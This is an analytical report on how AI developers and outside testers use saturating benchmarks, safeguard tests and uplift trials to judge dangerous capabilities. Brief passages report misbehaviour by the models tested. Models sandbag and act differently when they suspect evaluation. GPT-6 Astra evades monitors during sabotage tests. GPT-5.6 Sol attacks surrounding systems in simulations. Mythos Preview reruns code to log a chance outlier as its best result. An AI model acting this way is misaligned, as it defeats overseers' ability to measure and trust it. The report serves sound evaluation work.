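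In a second Dyno test, the model predicts whether modified shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly. The cut-off is the accuracy of a simple method based on an existing protein model, and there is no human baseline. Mythos 5.1 passed the test using only its own reasoning. Anthropic describes both Dyno tests as early indicators that measure an ability necessary but not sufficient for designing a new agent.

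### OpenAI's models and SecureBio's tests

In its April 2025 report on o3, OpenAI described a set of its own long-form biology questions as "reaching saturation". Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) were still well below the maximum at that point, and later OpenAI models have scored higher.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a VCT score of about 61% for one of the newest models, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio measured this score on the first version it received, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored about three points lower.

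GPT-6.2 Astra's apparent three-point gain over GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because variants of GPT-6.2 Astra differed from each other by about as much. SecureBio tested four variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards, and their VCT scores ranged from about 59% to 62%.

SecureBio also ran VCT-v2, an updated version that is harder to answer through shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which suggests that this model, at least, did not get much of its original score from clues in the answer options.

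On SecureBio's other question sets, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly higher than earlier models on human pathogens but lower on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, a test of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the model remained highly capable but was not a distinct step up from earlier models. The choice of test would have affected what a company reported, because the model's score rose slightly on VCT and fell slightly on World-Class Biology.

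These scores exclude questions that the model refused to answer. That choice can make a large difference, as in another SecureBio test, which measures whether an agent can evade the screening of DNA orders. With all safeguards removed, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had similar scores, 72.8% and 69.8%. With only the outer filters switched off, earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused every request, while the first GPT-6.2 variant refused just 2.1%. Counting refusals as failures would have made capability appear to jump, when the change was in the model's own safeguards. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

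SecureBio's ReproBAIT test leaves more room for higher scores. An agent reads scientific papers and tries to rebuild the biological AI tool they describe, and its result is compared with the published one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, exceeding the published result in some cases. Because scores can exceed 100%, the test can still measure improvement after a model has matched the original researchers.

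### Cyberattack

Anthropic defines its cyber risk tiers in words and did not name a test score that would mark the boundary between Tier 1 and Tier 2. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with attacks but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. The company placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

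Without a cut-off, these tests cannot rule out Tier 2 the way a low VCT score was once meant to rule out a biology threshold. They can compare models only until scores reach the ceiling, which has happened quickly on several of the tests.

| Test | Size | Results | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35 tasks used | Mythos Preview 100% | At the ceiling |
| CyberGym | 1,507 tasks | Opus 4.6 67%, Mythos Preview 83% | Retired by September as saturated |
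| Firefox 147 | 250 attempts | Opus 5 52.4%, Mythos 5 88.4%, Mythos 5.1 98.0% | Close to the ceiling |
| ExploitBench | 41 software flaws | Mythos 5.1 succeeded fully in 222 of 410 runs; GPT-6 Astra 100% | At or near the ceiling by November |
| OSS-Fuzz | About 830 starting points | Mythos 5.1 scored above zero in 78.7% of trials and got full marks on 17 targets | Stalled on finding flaws, room left on exploiting them |
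| ExploitGym | 869 tasks | Mythos 5.2 solved 341 | Room left, ceiling unknown |

Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench tasks in each of ten attempts. A score of 35 out of 35 supports a true success rate of at least about 92% on tasks of the same kind, by the earlier calculation. The ten repetitions show that the result is stable, but they barely raise that bound because they add no new tasks.

Anthropic decided that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models. It had also found grading errors that marked successful attempts as failures, so some scores in its earlier cards were too low. Scores can therefore understate ability for several model generations and then reach the test's ceiling almost as soon as someone fixes the errors.

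In April, Anthropic considered CyberGym a better measure of real ability than Cybench. In this test, a model gets a general description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83%, up from 67% for Opus 4.6. By September, about five months later, Anthropic had dropped the test from its system cards because it was saturated.

The Firefox test gives a model 50 groups of crashes from an old version of the browser and five attempts to turn each group into a working exploit. Some of the browser's normal defences are absent. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), but those attempts may not be independent. Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, whichever group the model had started from. If Mythos 5.1 did the same, its score would show that it could exploit a couple of flaws very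 reliably, not that it could exploit nearly all 50 groups.

Anthropic then ran the test without those two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models and used four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly scored higher than before. From a few transcripts, the company guessed that Sonnet 4.6 had previously recognised the two best flaws but wasted effort on them because it couldn't exploit them. Removing items had made the test easier for a weaker model, contrary to the usual assumption that difficulty is fixed.

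ExploitBench appeared in May 2026 and gives partial credit for 16 steps towards a working exploit in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Programs check each step and repeat the attack under changed conditions, so a memorised value will not work. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.80 steps. When the software prompted the model to keep trying after it had stopped early, the average rose to 12.61.

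OpenAI reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra. In November, thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* described the test as "essentially saturated" with Mythos 5.2. Companies may run the test with different software and settings, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Careful grading makes the high scores easier to believe, but models still reached the test's ceiling about six months after it was published.

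OSS-Fuzz shows that a single average can mislead. The test requires a model to find a new flaw in up-to-date software and then gain as much control through it as possible. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 scored above zero in 78.7%, 80.0% and 79.4% of trials, so they looked equally good at finding flaws. But Mythos 5.1 received full marks 17 times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. Ranking the models only on finding flaws would have missed these large differences in gaining control, which is the more dangerous skill.

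ExploitGym appears to have the most room left for scores to rise. According to thezvi, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, or 39%, but some of the tasks cannot be solved. Without knowing how many, nobody can say how close 39% is to the maximum possible score. The grading is also a weakness, because an AI judge checks whether an exploit used the intended flaw, and in Anthropic's runs the judge was the same model that took the test. A model that misunderstands the flaw while attacking may misunderstand it again while judging.

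Anthropic added another large test in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. With that many items, the 8-point gap is far too large to be chance. But the score is already high for a new test, and the models' training data may include descriptions of some of the flaws, since they are public.

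Simulated networks remained somewhat more useful in the April tests. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview several private "cyber ranges", in which an agent has to link many steps across different machines. It was the first model to complete a corporate range that the testers thought would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed on another that imitated industrial control systems. Anthropic treats these results as lower bounds because performance was still rising when the model reached its limit on how much text it could process. The completed range had no active defenders, which made it an easier target than a well-protected company.

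### AI research

Anthropic's main fixed test for AI research was a suite of engineering tasks reused across models. Most of the cut-offs correspond to the hours an expert would need to reach the same result. In the kernel task, for instance, a model must speed up a low-level program for AI chips. A 4-fold speed-up corresponds to one hour of expert work, a 200-fold speed-up to eight hours, and a 300-fold speed-up to 40 hours.

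| Task and measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel: best speed-up | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecasting: error, lower is better | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Language-model training: average speed-up | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | above 4× (4 to 8 hours) |
| Four-legged robot control: highest score | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 | above 12 (4 hours) |
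| New compiler: complex tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% (40 hours) |
| Second internal suite: score | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Opus 4.5 had already passed the cut-offs for language-model training, robot control and the second suite. In February, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" the levels at which benchmark tasks could no longer straightforwardly show that a model was below the company's AI-research threshold. Mythos Preview then passed the 40-hour marks on the kernel and forecasting tasks. Anthropic concluded that the suite "no longer provides evidence that capabilities are short of the thresholds of interest."

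The suite's open-ended tasks had not reached their ceiling and still clearly separated Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview set new highs on these tasks and was well ahead on most of them, although results had passed the scores that Anthropic chose in advance. Other tasks, scored from 0 to 1, no longer separated recent models, and Anthropic stopped reporting them.

The compiler task, in which a model has to write a program that translates a new programming language, is an exception. Mythos Preview passed 77.2% of the complex tests, well short of the 90% that corresponds to 40 hours of expert work. The card nonetheless describes the model as exceeding top human performance on all the tasks. The compiler result could still support a narrow claim about that skill, but one missed mark among so many passed ones is weak evidence about AI research in general.

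A model's score can depend strongly on the software around it, as it did in the kernel test. With Anthropic's standard software, Opus 4.6 achieved a speed-up of 190 times, just under the eight-hour mark. With experimental software, the same model reached 427 times, better than Mythos Preview's 399 times with the standard version. That was also well past the 40-hour mark, so the standard result alone would have wrongly placed Opus 4.6 below both marks.

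Anthropic found a bug in the testing system that could also have lowered scores. The bug limited models to 200,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) at a time, even if they could handle a million. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and updated the scores, but the corrections did not change its earlier findings.

Passing the 40-hour marks does not show that a model could do a week of a researcher's ordinary work. Each task has a clear goal and a quick, automatic measure of success, so a model can try many ideas and keep whatever improves its score. Much of research involves choosing a question, deciding which results to trust and abandoning a plan that is not working. Anthropic's threshold concerns replacing its researchers or dramatically accelerating AI progress, and the suite measures only some of the skills needed for either.

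Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem that came closer to this kind of work, though it still had an unusually clear way to check success. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind the solution, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and test those four. Mythos Preview had little time for experiments, so the result is a lower bound on its ability. However, it also evaluated its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

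By September, Anthropic no longer ran the old suite for Mythos 5.1. It had a newer test, CoBench, based on problems its engineers had solved. The model is given the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date and has to find the cause of a fault. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified.

Anthropic's rule-out argument is more direct for CoBench than for the kernel task. The company thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so it counted Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model could not. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, even though staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5.1 may have stopped its investigations earlier. If so, part of its shortfall from 85% came from how it used its budget, and better prompting might close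 that part.

METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 found the same divide between tasks. The model did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at a limited version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. It was still below expert level on an open-ended research report and a set of conceptual arguments. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models specifically for tasks like the speed contest, in which case part of the gain would come from that training.

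Models are now nearing the maximum score on fixed tests of longer work too. According to METR's findings, as thezvi quotes them, Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of the unpublished research tasks in an internal Anthropic benchmark. Each task represents about a month of academic work. The model also scored near the maximum on a long task on which previous models had solved between half and three quarters. Anthropic has since determined, based on the progress it expects from future models, that it meets its AI-research threshold.

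### Tests that developers choose, change and drop

The tests that remain in a card tend to be the ones on which models can still score higher, so the cards are not a random sample of evidence. In April, Anthropic left out biology tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated, along with two others that it had replaced or come to doubt. By September, it had also dropped Cybench, CyberGym and the AI-research suite. Dropping a test that no longer separates models is sensible, but a reader who looks only at the newest card will underestimate how many tests no longer work.

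Retiring a test also ends the series of comparable results across models. If Anthropic had run the kernel task on Mythos 5.1, the result could not have ruled anything out, but it would have shown whether the speed-up had stayed near 400 times or kept climbing. CoBench can't continue that series, because it is a different test and Anthropic has added problems to it since first reporting it.

Capability thresholds have changed too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. In April, the threshold for novel weapons was the ability to significantly help capable teams, and in September it was the ability to substitute for scarce human experts. The same score on Dyno's RNA test could therefore be close to one threshold and further from the other.

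Developers also decide how to interpret a score that passes a cut-off. On a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier for manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but they would have applied equally before the model reached that range.

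Models may also behave differently because they detect a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic said it was concerned that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The risk for capability scores is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms and its score understates what it can do.

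Outside testing removes some of the developer's control. SecureBio took OpenAI's advice on how to get the best performance from GPT-6.2 Astra but chose its own tests and methods. It had 18 days between first access on October 26 and its final report on November 13, and it received updated versions of the model partway through. Its VCT scores exclude refused questions, while Anthropic takes the best result from several versions of a model. A gap of two or three points between a SecureBio score and an Anthropic score is therefore not good evidence that one model knows more virology than the other.

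## How companies decide once the tests are passed, and what reviewers say

When a model passes a rule-out test, its developer loses an argument for release, but the result doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results alone are not a strong argument that the risk is high.

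A developer whose model has passed the tests can add safeguards as though the model had crossed the threshold, adopt a higher threshold with harder tests, or rely on its overall judgement of the model. Most developers do some of each.

### Adding safeguards while in doubt

As a precaution, Anthropic switched on protections it calls ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after concluding that the model might have the dangerous biological ability described in its policy. These protections include filters that check requests and answers for harmful content, and stronger security against theft of the model. In April 2025, OpenAI described its own models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in June it set out the stronger safeguards it was preparing.

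The doubt has ended differently in different cases.

| Case | First position | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology | Might have the ability (May 2025) | Anthropic still found it hard to be confident about a much stronger model in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's models, biology | Close to the High threshold (April to June 2025) | OpenAI rates its newest models High |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, biology and related weapons | Google could not rule out the ability (2025) | Google's further analysis found that the model had not reached the threshold |
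| Astra, cyberattack | OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability (August 7, 2026) | OpenAI rated the model Critical (September 1) |

The main argument for precaution is that unnecessary safeguards do far less damage than missing ones. Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer that waits for proof may have to start building them after the model is in use.

In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. After taking these precautions, it looked for rule-in evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested the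 model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

The expert exercise is much better evidence than the perfect score because nobody had published those flaws, so the model could not have memorised them. Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in hardened systems is also close to what OpenAI's Critical threshold describes. OpenAI released the model on September 3 and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

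Precaution works only if adequate safeguards exist and the company can afford them. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at a reasonable cost, but doubts it could do the same at higher levels. It cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Heavy requirements can also discourage a company from admitting that it has reached a threshold. GovAI lists this among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy, under which declaring that it had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause.

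A precautionary finding also does little to persuade anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could use the evidence to convince governments and competitors to act. Instead it had to tell them that it wasn't sure whether the model had reached it.

### Moving to a higher threshold

When a model scores near the maximum on a test, a harder version can still reveal limits in its abilities. In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave results on two versions of the company's main hacking test. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version, but none of the 13 in the second from start to finish.

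However, 13 challenges is a small sample. If the challenges are independent, a model that solved none of them could still have a true success rate as high as about 21% on challenges of that kind, by the same reasoning that gives a lower bound for a perfect score. There may also be a gap in difficulty between the two sets, in which case a model that had mastered the first could improve a good deal before solving anything in the second, without either score changing.

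Another problem with raising the threshold is that the developer decides what the higher threshold means. Once Anthropic had safeguards for known biological weapons, it concentrated on the threshold for novel ones. In April 2026, its policy defined that threshold as a model that could "significantly help" capable teams create them. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Claude Mythos Preview and many older models already qualified, because they made such teams more productive in general. It instead interpreted the threshold as a major change, such as constant access to a world-leading expert. It concluded that Mythos Preview fell short and said it would probably revise the wording.

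This reading is sensible, since a threshold that any good research assistant crosses would be useless. But Anthropic chose this reading when it already had a model that crossed the threshold as written, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company clarified the threshold or relaxed it.

Google's biology results raise the same difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the company's early warning for biological and related weapons. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, assessed under a revised framework, did not, although it scored significantly better on LAB-Bench and about the same on VCT. Google said the revised method considers how much additional harm a model might cause in the real world, while the old one focused on capability. The new method may well be better, but the change of method probably explains more of the different result than any difference between the models does. Google kept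 its biology safeguards as a precaution, so the new finding had little practical effect on that release.

### How large the early-warning margin should be

Google sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. The margin below that level therefore has to cover expected progress between assessments as well as errors in the tests.

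Suppose a dangerous model would score 80 on a test, scores rise 3 points a month, the developer runs a full assessment every four months, and weak prompting could hide another 5 points. Scores could rise 12 points between assessments, so the alert should be no higher than 80 − 12 − 5, or 63. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the limit should fall to 51. A model scoring 55 would set off the second alert but not the first.

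This calculation becomes unreliable near the maximum score, where a large gain in ability adds only a few points. A developer that extrapolated from recent scores in that range would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed and that a narrow margin was enough.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for adjustment in both directions. If progress is too fast for the existing margin, the company may test more often or change the alert threshold. It may also update the threshold if a model sets off an alert but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Otherwise, an alert set too low would go off for every later model and carry no information. But each increase leaves less room before the critical level and depends on the company's own judgement. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

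The margin can also lead a company to act without finding that the model is dangerous. Google explained in its Gemini 3 Pro report that it allows for the limits of its tests and of its understanding of the threat. If it still cannot rule out that a model has reached the critical level, it records that uncertainty and applies safeguards.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also covers this reporting, in a Safety and Security chapter that spells out relevant parts of the AI Act. GovAI found that the reports expected under the code broadly match the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026.

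### Relying on overall judgement

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, moved furthest towards overall judgement. The company must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it now concentrates on the total level of risk, including the effect of safeguards, and publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic wrote that it could not specify in detail beforehand which evaluations it would use to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers instead make "a strong argument" for safety, and concedes that companies may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

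Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed this way. The company admitted that its conclusions about capability increasingly relied on subjective judgement, because the model scored near the maximum on many of the tests that were easiest to interpret. It concluded that the model had not reached its AI-research threshold, which it defined as compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

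The main evidence was the experience of staff who had used the model heavily in their daily work. The Responsible Scaling Officer's impression was that it was not close to replacing them, especially the senior staff. Anthropic published a few of the failures behind this impression. In one, a user asked the model to make a program faster. After finishing the useful work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code to get a faster time by chance, and recorded one outlier as a new best. A fixed test that counts the best result would reward this behaviour, although a research manager would consider the result misleading and the extra runs a waste of computing time.

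Google makes the best argument for using this kind of evidence to judge a model's ability to do AI research. An attacker might work harder than the company's testers to get dangerous help from a model in biology or hacking, but nobody is likely to work much harder than an AI company at using models for AI research. The company's own progress is therefore a realistic test of that ability, and Google's framework allows it as evidence in this area alongside formal tests.

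Judgement can also lead to a stricter decision than the policy requires. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company said its scaling policy, which has no threshold for cyberattack, did not require it to withhold the model.

#### The staff survey

Anthropic also surveyed 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic considered the results consistent with its conclusion, since a model that cannot replace a beginner is unlikely to double the pace of the whole field.

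The company added that the numbers would probably have fallen if it had discussed the answers with the respondents, as it had done two months earlier in its survey about Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 16 people in that survey, 5 at first thought that replacement was likely within three months or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported a final count of zero, because each had an easier or different standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. It was reasonable to ask, since some of the five had given contradictory answers. But following up only the worrying answers can only lower the count, and some of the other 11 might have changed their minds in the opposite direction.

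The question also sets a high bar for concern. If all 18 people had put the chance of replacement at 40%, none would have counted as expecting it, but a developer could hardly claim to have ruled it out. Anthropic did not announce how many worrying answers would have changed its conclusion.

In answer to a separate question, technical staff estimated how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI help. Their answers varied widely and averaged about a fourfold gain. Anthropic estimated that this gain less than doubled the pace of overall progress, partly because research also needs computing power. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

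If the speed of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain in productivity makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.5, the same survey answers would mean that progress was already twice as fast. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumed link between productivity and progress, which is much harder to measure than a test score or a survey answer.

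### Reviews of the published reports

Outside reviewers complained about unexplained judgements well before version 3.0. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic justified their conclusions in the spring of 2025. The main complaint was that the companies published strong results and then declared the models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI still placed the model below its High threshold and did not explain what result would have put it above.

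Anthropic drew a similar objection when it gave Claude Opus 4 extra safeguards but judged that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need them. The company repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was the weaker model. Stein-Perlman replied that being weaker than a model that might be dangerous does not make a model safe.

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies underestimated their models. Anthropic scored one version of Claude Sonnet at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, while METR had scored the same version at 0.51. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its AI-research test, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. Differences this large mean that a low score is not very informative unless the reader knows how the company ran the test.

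Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the same three companies more systematically. They used STREAM, a reporting standard they had all helped to write, which lists what a report on chemical and biological tests should contain, such as the number of items, the performance of human experts and how testers tried to get the model's best performance. At least two analysts assessed most of the tests separately, and all three researchers then settled disagreements. They sent their findings to the companies and considered any objections before finalising them.

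Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, and 8 were fully met. Individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in Anthropic's Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 for the best in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report.

Some omissions changed how the results looked. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. OpenAI used the easier, single-answer format of VCT and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. On the harder format, SecureBio found that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may already have been close to saturation, so OpenAI's choice could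 have hidden a real gain.

None of the three reports specified what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues noted as partial exceptions that OpenAI sets indicative cut-offs internally and that Anthropic published cut-offs for individual tests, but neither company explained how it would combine the results into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh evidence as a whole, but they ask it to publish beforehand a non-binding set of results that would signal higher risk.

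The companies have since met some of these requests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic defined what would count as a notable result on each biology test. One test was an exercise with outside experts, in which a top rating from a third of them would have indicated a plausible ability to help with novel weapons. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro lists which alert thresholds the model reached. However, the evidence that mattered most in Anthropic's AI-research judgement on Mythos Preview had no cut-off.

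Reviewers can disagree even when reports are more detailed. When outside groups tested GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities in November 2026, Sequitur Research found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, while SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others. This may be because the groups used different tests. The model may also have recognised some tests and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had already reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, so unchanged scores and a lack of alarms do not rule this out.

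### Whether saturated tests can justify release

Companies and their critics agree more about saturated tests than the tone of the reviews suggests. Anthropic has stopped using its saturated tests to argue that risk is low. Chris Painter of METR said in February 2026 that it was becoming a stretch to rule out any threat with question-and-answer tests. The remaining disagreement is about what a developer should do when its other evidence is also weak.

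Whether a small survey and the impressions of staff are enough to support a release depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2025 policy put it on the company, so this evidence would have had to be strong enough to rule out the ability in question. Under version 3.0, Anthropic weighs the evidence as part of an overall assessment, and uncertainty alone does not trigger a fixed response. Peter Barnett, a co-author of the earlier paper on the limits of AI evaluations, argued that relying on the Opus 4.6 survey went against the spirit of the original policy, which would probably have required Anthropic to pause development.

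Anthropic defends the new policy by arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful competitors would carry on and set the pace, which could make matters worse. GovAI considers this problem real, and on balance prefers an openly weaker commitment to one that the company would not have kept. It also warns that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, since the policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only for highly capable models and heavily redacted reports. The argument about competitors may be a good reason to release a model whose abilities are uncertain, but it is not evidence of what those abilities are. A report that relies on it should state the uncertainty as plainly as if the company had decided to stop.

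### Whether safeguards make the answer less important

Anthropic argues that once it has adequate safeguards, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is persuasive for known biological weapons, because the company would apply the same filters to Mythos Preview whether it fell slightly above or slightly below the threshold. A more precise test would therefore not change the decision.

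The argument relies on tests of safeguards rather than tests of capability, and safeguard tests also have limits. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers of protection, including filters and account monitoring, so the case for release depends on how well those layers work together against someone who keeps trying.

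Models can also reach the best possible score on safeguard tests. In simulations that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. The test therefore can't show whether the next model is safer than Astra, and Astra may behave differently in situations unlike the simulation. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage, though it was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall.

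Filters on a public product offer little protection if someone steals the model or if the danger comes from use inside the company. Danger from internal use is central to AI research, where the developer is the main user and wants the ability that the threshold describes. In that area, Anthropic relies on monitoring its own development work, testing whether its models have dangerous goals, and researching better security.

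Even for misuse by outsiders, a developer has to know roughly how capable its model is before it can decide how strong the safeguards should be. Protections that stop an amateur may not stop a well-funded team of experts. The developer needs to find out whether its model could give such a team substantial help, and it can't learn that from a test that every recent model passes.

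## Human trials as a check on test scores

Capability thresholds describe what people could do with a model's help, but a fixed-item test usually measures what the model does on its own. Uplift trials measure how much difference that help makes, so their results can show whether a high test score supports the conclusion developers draw from it.

Testers divide people into groups, ideally at random. One group does a task with a model and the internet, and a control group does it with the internet alone. Graders score the work without knowing which group produced it. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differ much in skill or motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. The control group also shows how much people can do without the model, which the model's test score doesn't measure.

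Few companies had published human uplift trials by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan with or without Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg found the cut-off confusing because it required a fivefold improvement on a control score of 25%. If scores could not exceed 100%, the largest possible improvement was fourfold, so the trial had a ceiling that would have kept any model from reaching the cut-off.

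### Anthropic's virology protocol trial

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Each person had 16 hours. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

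| Group | Size | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| People using Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People using Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People using Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days and the later groups over three, so the comparison isn't exact. People using Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet, but they were far from the cut-off. Mythos Preview itself had passed the cut-offs on VCT and both long-form virology tasks.

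The scoring may be part of the explanation. A long-form task gives points for each good step, so a plan can earn 81% of the points and still contain a mistake that ruins it. The critical-failure count is a much stricter measure. A protocol at the cut-off fails 10% of the checks on average. If the checks were independent and equally hard, about 15% of such protocols would have no critical failure. People using Mythos Preview failed 24% of the checks, and at that rate, under the same assumptions, fewer than 1% of protocols would have none.

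An average may also be the wrong measure for misuse, since an attacker needs only one plan that works. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with the older Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's lower biology threshold concerns people with basic technical training, who would probably do worse than PhD biologists. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model has not reached that threshold, at least for this one procedure. Anthropic nonetheless kept its safeguards for known weapons.

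### What ten people per group can show

Suppose individual results have a standard deviation of 2 critical failures around their group's average. The table shows how far the measured difference between two groups could be from the true one, with 95% confidence. The last column shows the same margin for trials in which each person either succeeds or fails, with success rates near 50%.

| People in each group | Error in difference between average failures | Error in difference between success rates |
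|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±1.9 | ±44 percentage points |
| 30 | ±1.0 | ±25 points |
| 75 | ±0.6 | ±16 points |
| 300 | ±0.3 | ±8 points |

On this assumption, the true gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, measured at 2.3 failures, could be anything from about 0.5 to 4.1. With a standard deviation of 3, the range would include zero. The gap of 1.0 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could easily be due to chance, which may be why the newer model appeared to help less.

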